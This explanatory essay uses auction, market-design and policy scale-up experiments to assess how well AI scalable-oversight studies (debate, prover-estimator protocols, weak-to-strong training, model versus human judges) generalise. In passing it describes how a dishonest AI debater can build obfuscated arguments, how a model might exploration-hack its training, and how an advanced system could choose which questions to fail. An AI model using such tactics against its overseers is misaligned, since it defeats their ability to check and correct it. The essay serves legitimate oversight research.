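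Later work narrowed the claim. Dave Cliff showed in 1997 that random traders reach the competitive price only when the supply and demand curves have certain shapes, and that they miss it under some of the ordinary shapes Smith had used. According to *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, even the efficiency result depends on an overlooked trading rule. In Gode and Sunder's market, every trade cancelled all standing offers, so traders had to bid again.

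### When cleverer traders do worse

Clever traders could do worse than random ones, because they might hold out for a better price, which a random bidder never does.

Struski and colleagues ran Smith's first market with language models in place of students, ten times for each model. Markets of GPT-5.4 obtained between 36 and 67 per cent of the possible gains, depending on the period. Markets of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini began at 79 per cent and rose to 91. The larger model kept improving its offers by one cent and waiting for the other side to give way, and the 300-turn periods often ended before most of the useful trades had happened. Struski and colleagues warn that they didn't design the experiment to isolate the effect of model size, and more turns might have produced more trades. Even so, the double auction worked badly with traders that pursued profit too patiently, although it had worked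 with traders that had no strategy.

Chupilkin tested four models in the market from the table above under five sets of rules. In a call market, where traders submit sealed offers and a central procedure matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, the models obtained between 64 and 100 per cent of the gains. In a double auction where each trader had one turn per period, they obtained between 35 and 89 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result in the call market and the worst in the double auction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the double auction, but the other three models did better in the call market, so an experimenter who had tested only Claude would have recommended the wrong rules for the others.

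Chupilkin attributes the call market's success to the clearing procedure, which largely determines who trades. When the rules leave more to the participants, results depend more on what the participants are like, and the direction of this effect can differ from one set of rules to another. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), efficiency rose with ability, from 91.0 per cent for the weakest group of models to 98.9 for the strongest.

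### Software against people

The participants in all these markets had roughly equal ability. Oversight involves a gap in ability, so experiments that put unequal traders in the same market are more relevant. *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) reported the first of these, run at IBM. Earlier markets of only people and of only software had come close to perfect efficiency. When people and software traded together, the software consistently took more of the gains, and prices stayed far from the competitive level.

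Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the British government, reports averages over six experiments. People earned 87.6 per cent of what they would have made at the competitive price, and the software earned 102.6 per cent. A group can exceed 100 per cent by buying from the other group below the competitive price or selling to it above that price.

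In *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, De Luca and Cliff (2011) repeated the experiment with six people and six programs in each market. They tried three trading programs (ZIP, GDX and AA) in three sessions each. The first three columns of figures show efficiencies in per cent.

| Program | People | Software | Whole market | Software's extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 94.1 | 101.4 | 97.8 | 9% |
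| GDX | 86.6 | 104.0 | 95.4 | 23% |
| AA | 86.7 | 107.8 | 97.8 | 27% |

When people faced a better program, the total hardly changed, but their share of it did. This is what one would expect from the arithmetic of prices, although three sessions per program is a small sample. Some advantages can reduce the total too. Cartlidge and Cliff found that faster programs can make the whole market less efficient. In Foresight's own experiments, the software was less clearly superior when orders arrived gradually. This suggests that some of its lead came from the design that researchers had copied from Smith, in which all orders arrive at once.

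An economist who designs a market may care mainly about the total gains from trade, but an overseer is in the position of the slower trader and cares how the gains are divided. A judge who accepts a false answer has lost, however smoothly the exchange went. Das and colleagues would not have found their effect by testing only groups in which everyone was weak or everyone was strong. An oversight experiment therefore has to vary the gap in ability between the two sides as well as their general level.

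### Auction rules that nobody had used

In 1993 the US Congress authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction radio licences, which it had previously awarded through hearings and lotteries. A telephone company might want a licence for one region only if it also won the neighbouring ones, and theory did not show which auction rules would work best when licences were linked in this way. Several economists, including Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, proposed selling all the licences at once over many rounds. Bidding would stay open on every licence until a round brought no new bids on any of them, and companies that stopped bidding could not resume later.

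Charles Plott, who described the work in 1997, tested such rules with paid participants at the California Institute of Technology. Selling the licences together did better than selling them one at a time when licences were worth more in combination. In the experiments, prices also sometimes rose in bubbles if bidders could tell that a rival had dropped out, which theory had not predicted. Plott warned that the click of a key might be enough to reveal this. His team also tested the commission's own software for faults before the real sale.

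The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten national licences for $617 million, and a larger one that ended in March 1995 raised about $7 billion. The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2001 that the laboratory results carried over because the designers made the real auction resemble the laboratory one. They tested the rules, software and procedures together and then used them together, so they didn't have to assume that a single rule would have the same effect in different surroundings.

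The designers could not copy the bidders in the same way. Telephone companies had far more money at stake than the participants in Pasadena and hired game theorists to advise them. In a 1996–97 auction, US West and McLeod were competing for licence number 378, which covered Rochester, Minnesota. US West placed bids ending in 378 on licences in Iowa that McLeod had been winning. McLeod understood the threat and stopped bidding for Rochester. The FCC later limited bidders to preset amounts, so they could no longer send messages in the final digits.

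AI developers can follow the FCC's example up to a point. They control the protocol, so they can deploy exactly the rules, software and instructions they tested. But a superhuman debater may look for uses of those rules that no participant in the experiment thought of.

### What debate's guarantees assume

Irving and colleagues prove that the debater who defends the truth can always win if both sides play perfectly and the judge never errs. The theorem doesn't show that a real model could find the winning arguments. An honest win between weak debaters also doesn't show that the rules favored the truth, since the dishonest debater may have been bad at lying.

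Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems in front of less knowledgeable judges and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a trick that worked. In 2020 they described a trick they could not prevent by changing the rules, the obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater breaks a false claim into a long series of plausible steps with an error somewhere among them, and may not know where it is. The honest debater can know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to point to the faulty step. The judge can't accept "there must be a mistake somewhere" as a rebuttal, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument.

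The 2025 research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) alignment team describes the problem in terms of computation. A dishonest debater may be able to write an argument in polynomial time that an honest debater needs exponential time to refute. To see how this affects an experiment, suppose that writing a false argument of *n* steps takes *n*² operations, finding its flaw takes 2ⁿ, and both debaters are limited to the same number of operations.

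| Budget of each debater (operations) | Longest false argument one can write | Longest false argument the other can refute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 steps | 3 steps |
| 10,000 | 100 steps | 13 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 steps | 19 steps |

With the smallest budget, the honest debater can refute anything the dishonest one can write, so an experimenter would conclude that debate works. As both budgets grow, the honest debater falls further behind. The result changes with the debaters' general level of ability, even though the two are always equally able.

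### The prover–estimator reply

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new protocol in 2025 so that the honest side would not have to find the flaw. They call the two models the prover and the estimator.

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each of them is true.
3. The prover picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
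4. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

Suppose the prover offers an argument of 100 steps with an error that neither model can locate. The estimator can give each step a 99 per cent probability of being correct. If the steps are independent, the argument has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the estimator has rated it as probably wrong without identifying a faulty step. To win, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which it can't do reliably unless it can predict better than the estimator where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

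The main assumption is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps must not change the conclusion much. The example above fails this test. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9 per cent instead of 99, the probability of the whole argument rises from 37 to 90 per cent, and few estimators could reliably tell 99 from 99.9 per cent. An argument that rests on several independent pieces of evidence is more stable, because an error in one does not affect the others. A long mathematical proof is unstable, since one false step can invalidate it. An honest prover must also judge probabilities well enough to know which claim to pursue, and UK AISI listed weakening that requirement as an open problem before the proof of this result came out.

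Experimenters can test these assumptions on today's systems. UK AISI suggests making small changes to the outputs of people and models and measuring how much the results of an oversight protocol change. Stability depends at least partly on the subject under debate, so evidence about it may carry over to stronger systems better than evidence about a judge's accuracy. But a stronger prover has more freedom in how it breaks up its claim, and could look for an unstable way to do so.

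### Whether debaters would learn to play well

A guarantee about the best strategy applies only if training finds that strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats finding it as a separate problem. In the paper's model, two debaters face a series of questions without knowing exactly what rule the judge applies. After each debate they learn the verdict, but never the true answer.

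In some cases, debaters that each try to win never learn to answer correctly, while a pair that cooperates learns to after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments that will help them learn from the judge's verdict, whereas opponents choose arguments to win. Competition protects the judge when both debaters already play perfectly, but it can therefore also keep debaters from learning to play well.

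Lechner and colleagues also allow the judge to make mistakes. A good method for learning directly from labels eventually makes errors at about the rate at which the labels are wrong. Learning from debate can be much more sensitive to mistakes. For some problems, a learner with a perfect judge would make at most *d* mistakes, but *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. If *d* is 10 and the judge errs in one debate out of 50, the learner might be wrong about one time in five, leaving constants aside. These are worst cases, and training on ordinary questions may go much better. Still, a small error rate among judges in an experiment doesn't prove that a model trained on their verdicts will have a small error rate too.

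A sufficiently able model could also interfere with its own training. UK AISI warns that training might never reach the strategy the theory describes because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying out behaviour that training would then reinforce. It adds that the usual guarantees allow for a small share of failures, on the assumption that these are random. An advanced system might instead choose which questions it fails on, which would make an error rate of one in a thousand far more dangerous.

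### What greater ability leaves unchanged

Some properties of a protocol hold because the protocol enforces them. Gode and Sunder's budget-limited traders could not lose money, because they drew their random prices only from a range that ruled out a loss. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges could rely on verified quotations being in the story, however skilful the debater, though a more skilful debater could still pick quotations that gave a false impression. Enforcement fails if the system can tamper with whatever enforces the rules.

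Other properties come with a proof that they hold against every possible opponent. A program that accepts only valid mathematical proofs will reject a false theorem no matter who submits it, as long as the program has no bugs and the formal statement matches what people meant. Greater ability only helps a system find valid proofs, so a trial with a weak system will, if anything, understate how useful the method is. Debate offers this kind of protection only if the judge applies the rule correctly and the honest debater is able enough to find the replies.

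Rules can also make it pointless to try to outguess the other participants. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misstating what they want, whatever the others do. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is always at least as good as any other bid. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) argues that markets of AI agents need this property even more than markets of people do. It also suggests that some of its models may have failed to follow the more complicated rules, so a sound rule can perform badly in an experiment because the participants are weak.

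Like the prices and profits in the auctions, a judge's accuracy in a debate depends on the participants' ability. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so making both debaters more capable leaves accuracy unchanged only if it helps lying and refuting equally, and with obfuscated arguments it doesn't. Experiments can test this by strengthening the honest debater, the dishonest debater and the judge separately, and then both debaters together. If accuracy stays level from very weak debaters to the strongest available, the rules probably explain the result within that range. Beyond it, researchers need an argument about what "more capable" means. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists as an open question whether some notions of greater capability would make scalable oversight impossible.

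## Can a weak AI model take the place of a human overseer?

Some but not all results of the auction experiments depended on who took part. The overseer is also a participant in oversight experiments, and in many of them it is a language model, because models are cheap and fast. The results apply to people only if a weak model and a person respond to an oversight method in similar ways. Economists make a similar substitution when they study students instead of professionals, and they have spent longer testing whether it works.

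### Students in place of professionals

Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, reviewed experiments on subjects other than undergraduates, including professionals, children, psychiatric patients and animals. In most cases, a change in the rules or prices moved behaviour in the same direction in every group, and the groups differed only in how far it moved. For example, John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and colleagues gave rats a daily budget of lever presses to spend on drinks such as root beer and Tom Collins mix. When the price of one drink in lever presses fell, the rats drank more of it, even after the experimenters had cut the budget to just enough for what the rats had drunk before. Economic theory predicts the same of shoppers. Rats presumably don't calculate their best purchase, so two groups can respond to a price change in the same way even if they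 make decisions differently.

Professional participants cost more and are harder to recruit, so other researchers seldom repeat experiments that use them. Fréchette adds that they sometimes behave as if they were at work, even when the experiment has different rules.

An experiment with building contractors shows how this can happen. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, auctioned the right to supply an item whose cost nobody knew. The lowest bid won, as in a tender for construction work. The cost was a random amount between $50 and $250, and each bidder received a private estimate that could be up to *ε* dollars too high or too low. The winner earned their bid minus the true cost.

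Each estimate is right on average, but the winner is usually the bidder with the lowest estimate, which is probably too low. If *N* bidders take part and *c* is the lowest estimate, the expected cost is

$$c + \frac{N-1}{N+1}\,\varepsilon$$

With four bidders and an *ε* of 12, this is $7.20 above the estimate. A bidder who adds a margin of $5 to her estimate expects to earn $5, but she loses $2.20 on average when she wins with the lowest estimate. Economists call this mistake the winner's curse. According to *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001), three petroleum engineers first described it in 1971 to explain why oil companies had earned so little from offshore leases. Oil companies bid too much, rather than too little as contractors do, because the highest bid wins a lease.

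Dyer and colleagues compared economics students at the University of Houston with executives from local construction companies, who had more than 20 years of experience on average. In auctions with four bidders, the students lost an average of 37 cents per auction and the executives lost $1.01. If everyone had bid soundly, each winner would have earned about $5. The winner had made a bid so low that it would lose money on average in 66 per cent of the students' auctions and 67 per cent of the executives'.

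Only five executives took part, and they didn't behave exactly like the students. As the estimates became less precise, the executives lost more money, whereas the students began to make a profit. Dyer and colleagues also tried auctions with seven bidders, which make the winner's curse worse. The executives correctly raised their bids, but only slightly, and not by enough. Students in related experiments had instead bid more aggressively, but they had been making money before bidders were added, while the executives had been losing it.

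The executives seem to have taken the task seriously. They could have earned nearly $100 in three hours, and their bids followed their estimates. But one of them asked, "What is my overhead at this time?" In a real tender, firms bid differently partly because their costs differ, so the lowest bidder may be the one with the lowest costs. In the laboratory everyone faced the same cost, so a low estimate could only be a mistake. Real contractors can also sometimes renegotiate after winning, although everyone Dyer and colleagues interviewed knew of projects that had lost a lot of money. Dyer and colleagues concluded that the executives had learned rules of thumb that protected them in their own market, without learning the principle behind them. Those rules didn't help in an auction with no overheads and no familiar type of building to price.

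What bidders learn in the laboratory can be just as narrow. Kagel and Levin describe students who had already taken part in at least one such auction. These students earned $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four but lost 54 cents per auction in groups of six or seven.

The students were therefore good stand-ins for contractors in a laboratory auction. But neither group showed how contractors bid for real buildings, because firms that lost money on the average job would close. An oversight experiment could fail in the same way, even with professional overseers. A programmer who has reviewed colleagues' code for 20 years may have learned that a clear explanation usually comes with careful work. That rule could fail when the code comes from an AI system that explains everything clearly, including careless work.

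### A small model as supervisor

In their experiment, Burns and colleagues replaced the human overseer with a small language model. They used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. These models are now several generations old, but the study set the pattern for later work on weak-to-strong training.

On 22 sets of language tasks, all converted to yes-or-no questions, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap. The student therefore did not merely copy its supervisor's mistakes. When a confidence loss was added to its training, it recovered nearly 80 per cent.

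Ordinary training pushes the student towards the supervisor's label. The confidence loss also pushes it towards the answer it already favours. Let *w* be the supervisor's label and *s* the student's own answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let *α* be the weight on the student's answer. The student then trains towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha s$$

Suppose the supervisor answers yes, the student predicts no, and *α* is 0.6. The target probability of yes is then 0.4, so the student can keep its answer. This helps if the student is usually right when the two disagree, as it was on these language tasks. But if the student is confidently wrong, the confidence loss would preserve its wrong answer too. An overseer without correct labels could not easily tell the two cases apart.

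Results were much worse when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Reward models do this job, so it is the task closest to the real use of human feedback. Burns and colleagues describe the student as far from recovering the full gap on this task, even with their better methods, and conclude that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further improvements.

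"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also names two ways in which its experiment differs from people supervising a superhuman system. The first, imitation saliency, is that future models will probably copy their supervisors' errors more easily. The second, pretraining leakage, is that GPT-4 had already read a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, so the weak labels only had to bring out answers of a kind it had seen before. A superhuman system may know things that nobody has written down, and weak labels may be less able to bring these out. Both differences make the experiment easier than supervising a superhuman system, which suggests that the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be lower with human supervisors.

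However, a person can investigate an example before labelling it, by running a program, asking questions or calling a colleague, which the small supervisor did not do. Human errors may also follow different patterns from a small model's, and nobody knows whether a student model would be more or less likely to copy them. The experiment is good evidence that a model can outperform a flawed supervisor, but it involved no people, so it can't show how human supervision would differ from a small model's.

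### Hiding the text from the judge

A debate experiment needs a judge who knows less or can do less than the debaters. The early experiments created this difference by hiding the QuALITY stories from the judge.

In 2022, people who judged debates of one or two turns did no better than people who saw no debate. Michael and colleagues then found that longer debates between skilled human debaters did help, but Kenton and colleagues recount that the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced those debaters. The 2023 model debated too poorly to stand in for a person, so a researcher who had tested only GPT-4 would have wrongly rejected debate. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had stronger models debate questions about the stories and improved their arguments by choosing the most persuasive of several drafts. Debate then helped both human judges and weaker model judges.

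This agreement between people and models suggests that a weak model can stand in for a person when both lack the same facts. A judge who hasn't read the story needs the relevant passage, and a verified quotation supplies it to anyone who can read. To see how much of the problem was missing information, Kenton and colleagues gave some judges the whole article. Every model they tested, including the weakest, judged more accurately with the article than with a debate about it. The overseer of a superhuman system can't be helped this way, because the difficulty there is understanding the material.

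*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that hiding information from a judge is a poor substitute for a capability gap, because a judge who has every relevant fact may still accept a false argument that is too sophisticated to see through.

### When the judge sees everything

Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap with the same debaters, two copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and judges of four different strengths. When the researchers hid an article from the judges, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than when answering alone. When they hid nothing, the effect of debate on text questions depended on the judge.

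| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (P = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference (P = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two judges of intermediate capability the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no debater more capable than itself to learn from. If they are right, debate helps only within some range of capability gaps, and this experiment can't show whether the gap between people and a superhuman system would fall within that range.

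Debate looked better when a debater could choose which answer to defend. When a lone adviser argued for the answer it believed, judges trusted it almost as much when it was wrong as when it was right. When a debater did the same against an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. That tradeoff might be acceptable if the judgments are used to train the system, because approving wrong answers teaches the system to repeat them.

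Models may also be worse at judging debates than their general ability would suggest. Developers train them mainly to answer questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues suspect they have had little practice weighing opposing arguments. When the researchers told judges to reason step by step before deciding, accuracy fell or stayed the same, perhaps because the weak judges relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. Kenton and colleagues recommended testing human judges for comparison.

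Jiang and colleagues tested an alternative to debate on expert-level questions, again using model judges weaker than the models they judged. In their method, two advisers who disagree look for the exact point on which they differ, and either may adopt the other's answer. Judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method and 49.2 per cent with debate.

But the improvement may have little to do with the judge. Suppose one adviser starts with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. Let *T* be the share of questions on which they end up agreeing on the truth, *S* the share on which they remain divided, and *q* the judge's chance of then picking the right side. If the judge accepts whatever the advisers agree on, accuracy is

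$$T + qS$$

Debaters can't change sides, so they always disagree (*S* is 1), and a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. If advisers agree on the truth in 50 per cent of cases, agree on a falsehood in 20 per cent and disagree in 30 per cent, the same judge is right 65 per cent of the time. Replacing a human judge with a weak model would hardly matter with these advisers, but only because the judge decides just 30 per cent of the cases. Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers are generally honest, which is one of the things an overseer needs to find out.

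### The same debates before people and models

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published the comparison that Kenton and colleagues had asked for, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. According to the true statement, the United States banned such flights and held back an existing market. According to the false one, it paid for research and gave up because the technology was not viable.

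Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Judges chose a statement, reported their confidence, read the debate and chose again. In the consultancy condition, a single copy of Claude advised the judges. No text was hidden from the judges.

Carro and colleagues analysed answers from 507 people recruited online and divided among five conditions. The main result comes from the 92 people who read a debate alone and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (P = 0.028): 19 people changed from the false statement to the true one, and four changed the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did after a debate.

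The gain of 16 points probably overstates the effect. The 92 people started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and finished with 53 correct answers, which is not clearly better than guessing. In two other conditions, people also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from about 48 to 59 per cent, with 58 changing to the true statement and 25 changing away from it. This gain of ten points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

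The evidence that debate is better than consultancy for people is weaker. The consultancy group was small, and a rough calculation from the published numbers suggests that chance alone could produce the difference in final accuracy between the 92 and the 80 about one time in four.

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models. They first tested the models with their own knowledge, then told each model to hold a true or false general belief about the topic, so that it would start out wrong about as often as people did. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

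| Judge | Own knowledge, before | Own knowledge, after | Assigned beliefs, before | Assigned beliefs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 62.8 | 53.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2 | 58.6 | 63.1 | 43.8 |
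| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | 44.2 | 39.8 |

When the models relied on their own knowledge, only GPT-5.2 clearly improved. All three small open models at the bottom of the table lost accuracy, though only Gemma's loss was statistically significant. The paper's title is too sweeping, however, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained about ten and seven points when they started from assigned beliefs, much like the 324 people. A researcher using Gemini 2.5 Pro with assigned beliefs as a stand-in would have predicted the human result well, but one using Qwen would have predicted that debate lowers accuracy.

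### Why the models differed from people

The strong models already knew most of the answers, probably because the facts were in their training data, and a judge that starts at 93 per cent can't gain 16 points. People did not know the facts, and the debates supplied them. In the debate about supersonic flight, for example, one debater mentioned that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. Carro and colleagues hid no text, but people still lacked information that the models had, so the human result is more like the earlier experiments with hidden stories than it first appears. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that debate may help most when it supplies missing information.

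Assigning false beliefs to a model lowers its starting score but doesn't make it ignorant. The models had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave them good reasons. Some seem to have followed the first instruction more closely. When GPT-5.2 was assigned a true belief, debate raised its accuracy from 86 to 99 per cent, but when it was assigned a false one, its accuracy fell from 17 to 6 per cent. The 92 people weren't playing a part. Those with a false general belief improved from 20 to 44 per cent, although this subgroup was too small to give a firm result.

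The small models also favoured whichever argument came first, a fault that has little to do with knowledge. Llama, using its own knowledge, was right in 83 per cent of cases when the true side came first and in 42 per cent when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4, tested with assigned beliefs, showed no such preference. If a model with this bias is the judge, a researcher may conclude that debate has failed when the order of the arguments caused the judge's errors.

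The size of the capability gap doesn't explain the results by itself. Carro and colleagues think the gap was largest for people and the small models and smallest for the strong models, yet people gained and the small models didn't. People and models differ in many ways besides ability, and the experiment didn't vary the gap separately from those other differences.

The questions were also fairly simple, since each depended on a fact rather than a long chain of reasoning. They covered only ten topics, and Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them. People might do much worse at judging a debate about a difficult proof, where learning one more fact would not settle the matter.

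### Weak judges that did gain from debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reported that some weak models benefit from debate even when they see everything. One model proposes an answer and defends it, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a position it believes is false. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic, which is a fairer test than one using an adviser who has to lie half the time.

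The experiments used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. The score, macro-F1, is the average of how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70 per cent of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 41. The table also shows how often judges worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict.

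| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from critic, in points | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

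The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions, but it remained statistically significant.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Neither pair met either condition, so we can't tell from the experiment whether missing just one would be enough to prevent a gain. With only five pairs, the explanation is also still a hypothesis.

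Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later replies had no measurable effect. On the programming problems, a second adviser without a critic's role didn't produce the same improvement, so the extra computing power doesn't explain the critic's benefit.

These results don't contradict those of Carro and colleagues. Gemini 3 Flash was a judge in both studies. It gained 14 points on the puzzles and one to three on the factual questions, so its benefit from debate depended on the task and the rules. A judge can test an objection against the examples in a puzzle, but on a question about aviation policy, a judge without sources can only compare it with what it remembers. The baselines also differed, since Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a one-sided defence, while Carro and colleagues compared it with the judge's own first answer.

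Elasky and colleagues tested no people, so their study can't show whether people would behave like the judges that checked or those that summarised. But it suggests that researchers choosing a model to stand in for a person should look at whether both check a critic's objections on the same task. A judge can benefit from a critic even on problems it mostly can't solve alone, as Gemini 3 Flash did on puzzles of which it could solve only an eighth. This was possible because a proposed rule for a puzzle is much easier to test than to discover. A superhuman critic would almost certainly be better than any person at spotting wrong answers, but the person would still need a way to check its objections.

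## Do results from small models hold for large ones?

Elasky and colleagues tested two pairs of Qwen models on programming problems, and only the larger pair gained from a critic. A researcher who could afford only the smaller pair would have concluded that critics don't help on this task. Across all five pairs of models tested, the three that gained were the most capable, but Elasky and colleagues could not separate the effect of general ability from that of the critic's advantage over the judge.

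Experimenters usually test models smaller than the ones they care about, because large models are expensive to train and run. They then have to judge whether the results will hold for the larger models, much as a government has to judge whether a programme that worked for a few hundred people will work for millions.

### Why effects change with scale

Pilot programmes often work better than the full-scale programmes that follow them, a drop that researchers who study public services call the voltage effect. *The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) sorts its causes into three groups. First, some pilot results are partly luck. Second, some pilots recruit people who respond unusually well. Fortified salt, for example, reduced anaemia in early studies but not in a later one, perhaps because the early studies had targeted adolescent women. Third, growth can itself change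 a programme's circumstances.

One reason is that some inputs can't be scaled up. After an experiment in Tennessee showed promising results from smaller school classes, California reduced class sizes across the state. It needed far more teachers and hired many who had neither experience nor full certification. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin found that these hires weakened the benefit of smaller classes, especially in schools with many poor or minority pupils, and the gains were much smaller than in Tennessee. The Tennessee experiment didn't reveal this problem because a programme of its size needed far fewer teachers.

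Davis, Guryan and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Economics of Scale-Up* that most social programmes must either pay more per person or accept lower quality as they grow, because skilled teachers, nurses and social workers are scarce. Growth sometimes reduces costs instead. A programme for improving behaviour in American schools became cheaper per school as states trained their own coaches.

Davis and colleagues also propose a way to learn about a large programme from a small trial. For example, a tutoring scheme might need 20 tutors for its trial and 2,000 nationwide. Organisers would ordinarily hire the best 20 applicants for the trial. Under the proposal, they would instead identify the 2,000 people they would hire nationwide and draw 20 of them at random. The trial would cost about the same, but its tutors would be as good, on average, as those in the national scheme.

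In VoxDev's *Scaling policy ideas in developing countries* (2025), List recommends a similar approach. A normal trial compares a programme with no programme. He would add a third group that gets the version people would receive at full scale. If the programme sends visitors to coach parents at home, the trial would include visitors of ordinary ability from the start, even though hiring only excellent ones would make the first results look better.

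Oversight experiments could use the same method for their human judges. A developer can copy a model a thousand times without losing quality, but it can't hire a thousand people as careful as the dozen in a study. If researchers drew their judges at random from the people who would do the job, a small study could show how well the larger workforce would judge.

People in a programme can also affect one another, which economists call a spillover. Suppose 1,000 people in a town are looking for work and employers have 500 jobs to fill. A trial gives ten of them a course in writing applications, which raises their chances of getting a job from 50 to 80 per cent, at the expense of the other 990. If all 1,000 take the course, there are still only 500 jobs, so everyone's chance is 50 per cent again. The trial measured the effect correctly, but the effect depended on few people taking the course.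 An experiment in which one AI agent works alone could likewise miss effects that arise when thousands of agents build on one another's work.

Sometimes a programme fails at scale because nobody carried it out properly. Tennessee later gave money to its poorest school districts to reduce class sizes. Test scores didn't improve, but this is weak evidence about small classes because the average class only shrank from 26 pupils to 25. Similarly, a company might adopt a debate protocol that worked when judges had ten minutes per question, but give its own judges only one.

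### When large groups don't behave like small ones

Economists long assumed that people contribute less to a common cause as their group gets larger. Experiments on this question mostly used groups of ten or fewer. In a typical public goods game, a player receives tokens and can either keep each one, which earns a cent, or put it in a group account. Every member of the group then earns *r* cents from that token, where *r* is less than 1. Giving always costs the giver money, but it benefits the group as a whole. If *r* is 0.30, a token in the group account earns 1.2 cents in total for a group of four and 30 cents for a group of 100.

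Isaac and Walker (1988) compared groups of four and ten in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*. Players gave more when *r* was higher, but group size made no clear difference by itself. Critics could object that ten people are not a large group.

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reported 87 new experiments with 1,908 students, in groups of up to 100. Each student received 50 tokens in every round. A laboratory couldn't seat 100 people, and paying them all would have cost too much, so most experiments ran over several weeks and students earned up to three extra points on their course grade instead of cash. Isaac and colleagues first checked that small groups behaved much as they had in the earlier cash experiments. They then found that large groups behaved differently from small ones.

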